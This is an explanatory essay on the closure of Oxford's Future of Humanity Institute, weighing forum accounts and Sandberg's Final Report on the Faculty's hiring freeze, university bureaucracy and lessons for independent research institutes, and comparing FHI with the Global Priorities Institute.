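Ben Pace, a member of LessWrong's team, suggested under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* that the closure had a lot to do with FHI's growth. He had heard that the governance team and the programme for young researchers had hired many junior people, which the university disliked. He also called Oxford a terrible bureaucracy, citing an order to remove some plants because the university could not commit to watering them. Pace said that this was gossip. Kulveit, who was at FHI from 2018 to 2023, replied that Pace's account seemed misleading or only a small part of the story, but did not say what the larger part was.

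Other evidence supports Pace's view that growth mattered, though not the specific point about junior staff. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef with many holes where odd fish can hide. FHI "grew too big for its hole" and then had to either live exposed or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours. Ough says FHI became larger than the Faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Faculty staff had to process FHI's contracts, visas and grants.

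FHI's employment practices also made the freeze more damaging. It hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. This worked while FHI could replace those who left. Once it could no longer hire, ordinary turnover was enough to empty it within a few years, without any further decision by the Faculty.

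FHI's growth explains the freeze better than it explains the closure. The reason Oxford gave Bostrom, a lack of capacity, would have made sense in 2020, but by late 2023 FHI was a fraction of its former size. Ough points out that within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with entirely different staff. The Faculty also still housed GPI, which worked on related questions and, as a LessWrong commenter observed, seemed to have navigated Oxford better. So the Faculty could manage similar institutes. Perhaps the Faculty meant that FHI needed more managing than others of its size, which would bring the official reason close to the one Ó hÉigeartaigh gave.

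FHI did not close for lack of money. When Richard Chappell expressed shock at the fundraising freeze, an anonymous commenter replied that FHI had had at least about £10 million in the bank in 2020, so the freeze need not have been fatal. The commenter inferred this figure from the unspent part of the £13.3 million grant. Sandberg does not give a balance for 2020 or say how much of the grant Open Philanthropy had paid by then. He blames the unspent money on the Faculty's limited capacity to process hiring and on its later freezes. If he is right, raising more money would not have helped, because FHI could not spend what it already had on hiring staff.

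### What the Faculty has never explained

The commenter then rephrased Chappell's question, asking what problems at FHI could have led the Faculty to take such an unusual step, and why nobody had resolved them in the following two or three years. The Faculty has not publicly answered either part. It has not said whether it was reacting to the number of staff, broken rules, Bostrom personally or the kind of work FHI did. It has not said what FHI needed to do to end the freeze, although it sometimes negotiated exceptions and so must have had some idea of what it would accept. It also has not explained why it let the remaining contracts lapse within months of Bostrom's return.

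The Faculty may have stayed silent simply because universities seldom discuss individual employees in public, but it could still have explained restrictions that applied to the whole institute for more than three years.

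## What lessons did they draw about universities and independent institutes?

The Faculty has never explained itself, so people who wanted another FHI had to draw their lessons mostly from the institute's account. One commenter thought such an institute might do better outside a university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it could exist inside one if it chose its fights more carefully than FHI had.

### What Oxford gave FHI and what it cost

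In the Final Report, Sandberg printed a 2018 poem by Bostrom about why FHI was at Oxford. Bostrom describes the university as a big, creaky wheel with a thousand rules "to keep things from changing". But he adds that its inefficiency left hiding places where odd projects could grow, and that people with strange ideas were safer from ridicule in a place where others still wore mortar boards.

Oxford's protection mattered most at the beginning, when FHI had neither the track record nor the established discipline that academic funders usually want. About 60% of the institute's money up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had funded, so FHI would probably not have existed without the university.

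Later, Oxford gave FHI access to students. FHI's doctoral scholars came from subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, and an independent organisation would have struggled to recruit so widely. Yet FHI's staff did not have to teach and, according to Ough, felt less and less pressure to publish in the traditional way.

In return, FHI had to hire by Oxford's rules. Besides the difficulty with senior people from other disciplines, Sandberg says the university made it impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. In some cases this practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. In the early years, candidates also had to make sense to the outside Faculty members on the appointment panels. FHI had to keep pay within Oxford's scales however much donors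 offered, although some operations staff could have earned corporate salaries.

Some costs were petty. FHI's last office building had a nap room that university employees were not allowed to use.

### The team that left and the project that could not grow

Sandberg says that GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to escape the Faculty's administrative restrictions and has had great success since. This makes it the best single example in favor of independence, but it had already spent four years at Oxford and done its founding work there. Its history is therefore better evidence for leaving a university at the right moment than for never joining one.

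Sandberg says FHI usually worked in much this way. It would find a neglected topic, raise it in a "greenhouse", and release it once a field had formed. GovAI fits that pattern, though the Faculty's restrictions seem to have affected the timing as much as any plan of FHI's did.

Jan Kulveit's COVID-19 forecasting project ran into a different limit when it tried to expand. Its first version gave tailored analysis to officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day, so Oxford's rules did not stop FHI's researchers from starting quickly. But the university found the grant to expand the project too difficult to accept. An independent organisation could have accepted the money and signed the contracts itself. This is one case, told by the project's leader, but it suggests that Oxford was better suited to producing research than to running a daily service for governments.

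### Why FHI stayed

FHI's senior staff looked for solutions, and Ough gives reasons why two of their plans failed. Staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued their association with it. They suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the proposed move to the Faculty of Physics, but Ough reports no direct evidence of this. He does not say why FHI never joined one of Oxford's colleges or handed its management to a chief executive while Bostrom directed the research.

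Other people were considering FHI's options too. A commenter under *FHI has shut down yesterday* had been consulted for a review of the institute's position within Oxford, some time before Bostrom's 1996 email became public. Someone who had worked at FHI recalled that the Faculty formally reviewed the institute in early 2022, but said they never heard the outcome.

Staff had good reason to value Oxford's name, but it was worth less to them each year that they could not hire. GovAI left while it still had a full team. By 2023 FHI had far fewer people to move, and its director was suspended for much of that year. The best time for the staff to leave together was probably 2020 or 2021, when many of them still hoped to negotiate.

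### Was friction the price of independence?

The most heated argument in Stafforini's thread began when Oliver Habryka answered Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism of Bostrom's management. Habryka compared FHI with two Cambridge-based centres where Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). His argument went roughly like this:

1. Universities put pressure on unusual institutes to become more conventional.
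2. Institutes that give in lose their integrity and stop producing good ideas, as CSER and CFI did.
3. FHI did not give in, and it kept its independence for longer than any other institute in a similar position.
4. Resisting such pressure leads to conflict, and people in a conflict make visible mistakes.
5. FHI's bad relations with Oxford were therefore mostly a price worth paying, and its history is more a success than a failure.

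Habryka allowed that some of the credit might belong to people such as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Carrick Flynn, and that there was probably some way to have had the benefits of both.

There is good evidence that FHI kept producing original work for many years. Habryka offered almost no evidence in the thread that CSER and CFI had declined. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself linked to what he thought was the relevant criticism, Habryka's 2019 comments on a strategy article by the two centres' leaders. Habryka confirmed that he had meant this piece, but said he had since changed his mind about some of it.

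Arepo downvoted one of Habryka's comments for not saying what the Cambridge centres were doing wrong. Habryka told another critic that nobody demands a full justification for praise, and that he would not hold criticism to a higher standard. That may be a fair rule for a forum, but it gives readers no reason to share his view of the centres.

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Habryka had conflated intellectual integrity, following the host's procedures, and managing relations with its administrators, which he said sometimes overlapped but often very little. He wrote that an institute that is weird along one dimension should usually "try to be 'easy' along others". He added that FHI's refusals had often taken up more of its own staff's time than cooperating would have. His main evidence was that things improved after he began meeting the Faculty's head of administration each month in 2011.

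He also denied that CSER and CFI had been bad for the world, though he said that professional constraints limited what he could say about them. Both had turned out quite differently from what he would have built, better in some ways and worse in others. But he had never had Bostrom's power. When he took over at CSER, reluctantly and with Bostrom's encouragement, he was far from being a professor. The centre already had a board of senior professors, most of whom did not work in the field, and the founder who agreed with him most had taken a hands-off role. By 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh could see how this might limit him and talked to Bostrom about resigning. Bostrom persuaded him to stay.

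If this account is right, CSER is a poor test of Habryka's argument. It shows what can happen when a junior director shares control with senior professors from other fields. To support his argument, Habryka needed an example of an institute that had a founder as powerful as Bostrom and became too cautious because it followed the university's procedures, but he did not name one.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that Bostrom's stubbornness had contributed to both FHI's intellectual independence and its administrative trouble, and wished only that Bostrom had applied it "more selectively". But someone who is stubborn about research may find it hard not to be stubborn about administration too. The obvious remedy was to appoint a chief executive, which FHI's senior staff discussed but never did. Some of Oxford's procedures also affected the research, because they determined whom FHI could hire and whether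 Kulveit could expand his project.

Sandberg's account of FHI's funding further weakens Habryka's case. He says that in the early years FHI's members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and sometimes studied less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Large, unrestricted grants from a sympathetic foundation later freed them to follow their own priorities. FHI seems to have owed its independence at least as much to its funders as to its fights with the Faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about procedure is stronger than Habryka's. Habryka's fear that universities slowly make unusual institutes conventional may still be right, but the thread contains little evidence for it, and he moved partway towards Ó hÉigeartaigh's position before the exchange ended.

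### Advice on starting another FHI

In a section of the Final Report for readers who want to start another FHI, Sandberg recommends putting ideas and able people first, tolerating eccentrics, and holding few planning meetings. He would shield researchers from the university's bureaucracy without ignoring its politics. Elsewhere in the report, he argues that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a large sum, and that operations staff should be curious people who understand what the research is for. FHI's most successful operations staff joined its discussions and helped write papers.

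He never says whether the next FHI should be in a university. He quotes an unnamed member who doubted that structure mattered much. The member attributed FHI's success to rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and thought that an administrator who copied its organisation chart would be practising a "cargo cult". That is probably true, but it gives little help in choosing where to put an institute.

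Readers objected most to Sandberg's advice on contracts. He recommends FHI's short renewable contracts, which let the institute hire people who might not work out. He adds that FHI selected for people who loved the work, "as opposed to careerists".

The philosopher Richard Chappell thought short contracts were acceptable for untested junior researchers. But he pointed out that they keep out mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never give up a permanent post for a temporary one. He added that such people may have a lot to offer, and that being unwilling to risk their careers does not make them careerists in the insulting sense.

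Another commenter, ClimateDoc, thought short contracts probably harmed many people's mental health and put off good candidates who could not cope with the worry. ClimateDoc also questioned the reason for them, and suggested that if FHI used them to get around a university's rules on dismissal, the lesson might be to set up outside a university and offer reasonable job security.

This is a good objection, because the short contracts were a way around a problem caused by being at Oxford, and an institute elsewhere might not need them. They also deprived FHI's staff of much of the job security that might make a university post worth its restrictions. When the Faculty decided to end the institute, it could let their contracts run out.

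### The institute that got on better with Oxford

In 2024 the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) seemed to be proof that FHI could have avoided its troubles. One commenter under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* thought GPI had navigated Oxford better and called it the closest thing to FHI still there. Someone who had worked at FHI had already compared the two institutes in more detail on the EA Forum, in reply to a user who blamed a general hiring freeze at Oxford during the pandemic. GPI was in the same Faculty, used the same offices and had some of the same funders, the former staff member wrote, yet it was still recruiting long after FHI lost the ability to do so in early 2021.

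GPI is also some evidence against Habryka's view. It studied the long-term future, AI takeover and the moral status of digital minds, and its staff published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*. One of them, David Thorstad, used several of those papers to criticize common arguments for prioritizing existential risk. So an institute could get along with the Faculty and still work on strange questions, including whether its own community was wrong. But Ough calls GPI "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand, so the Faculty may have found it easier to work with.

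The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) later announced on its website that it too had closed, at the end of July 2025, after seven years. It listed its papers, its 20 academic workshops and the universities where its former research assistants in economics had gone, and said that a community of interested researchers would continue many of its lines of work. It gave no reason for closing, so outsiders cannot tell whether Oxford, the funders or the institute's own staff made the decision.

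This closure seems to have drawn much less attention on the forums. A June 2026 copy of the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page, which collects posts about GPI, listed none announcing the closure and still described the institute in the present tense. Users may have discussed the news in comments or in posts without the label. But readers had shown interest in GPI before. The same page lists an April 2023 post in which Eva Vivalt set out her plans as GPI's incoming director. It had 236 points, slightly more than Stafforini's post on the end of FHI.

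GPI's closure is consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, since he said that cooperation would have saved FHI a great deal of trouble, not that it would keep an institute open forever. But it counts against a simpler lesson that some readers might have drawn in 2024, that an institute can secure its place at Oxford by publishing in good journals and getting on with the Faculty. FHI lasted more than twice as long as GPI despite its fights.

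### Funders, and where the work went

An independent institute has no Faculty to freeze its hiring, but it still needs funders, as FHI and GPI did. According to the EA Forum page, GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. Both institutes therefore depended on a host university as well as philanthropists, and the loss of either could have ended them.

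Funders can also steer research as firmly as a faculty does. The reinsurance company Amlin provided about a fifth of FHI's money up to 2016, and in return FHI studied the risks that arise when insurers all rely on the same imperfect catastrophe models. Sandberg found the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to others.

Dependence on a single large foundation became a more pressing worry after FHI closed. In 2024 Good Ventures, the philanthropy of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz that makes its grants through Open Philanthropy, announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which accounted for less than 5% of its annual grants. It also said that it did not plan to expand into new causes in the near term. A later EA Forum comment reported, at second hand, that Open Philanthropy (by then Coefficient Giving) had removed or restructured its team for setting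 priorities among global catastrophic risks in mid-2025. A funder that is not looking for new causes is a poor match for an institute like FHI, which specialised in finding subjects that nobody yet funded, though none of this shows that the foundation would turn down a new FHI.

FHI's former staff have since moved to several kinds of organization. Toby Newberry, who had worked at FHI and GPI, was the director of Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative when it was registered. That was in the same month Oxford cleared Bostrom, so he had the beginnings of an independent base before the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Fin Moorhouse works at Forethought. According to Ough, Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research.

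Ord stayed at Oxford by moving to the Oxford Martin School, where he works on AI governance. The institute as a whole had failed to make a similar move within the university.

Research on digital minds fared worse, as it found a second home at GPI, in the same Faculty, and then lost it within about two years. Patrick Butlin, lead author on FHI's 2023 paper on consciousness in AI, appears in GPI's publication list as a member of its staff, with papers on the subject from 2024 and 2025. A smaller part of GPI's programme survived at Oxford. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *UOI Annual Report 2026* (2026) mentions the Parfit Memorial Lecture, a series that GPI used to host to interest academic philosophers in its questions. The Uehiro institute grew out of the centre for practical ethics where FHI began.

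In his personal essay on the closure, Sandberg wrote that he wanted more organisations like FHI "but not thinking alike". Each would be close-knit enough to develop serious ideas and separate enough from the others to criticise them. He called this a metapopulation, a term from ecology for a species that lives in scattered groups and can survive the loss of any one of them. This arrangement would work less well if all the organisations depended on the same foundation for money.
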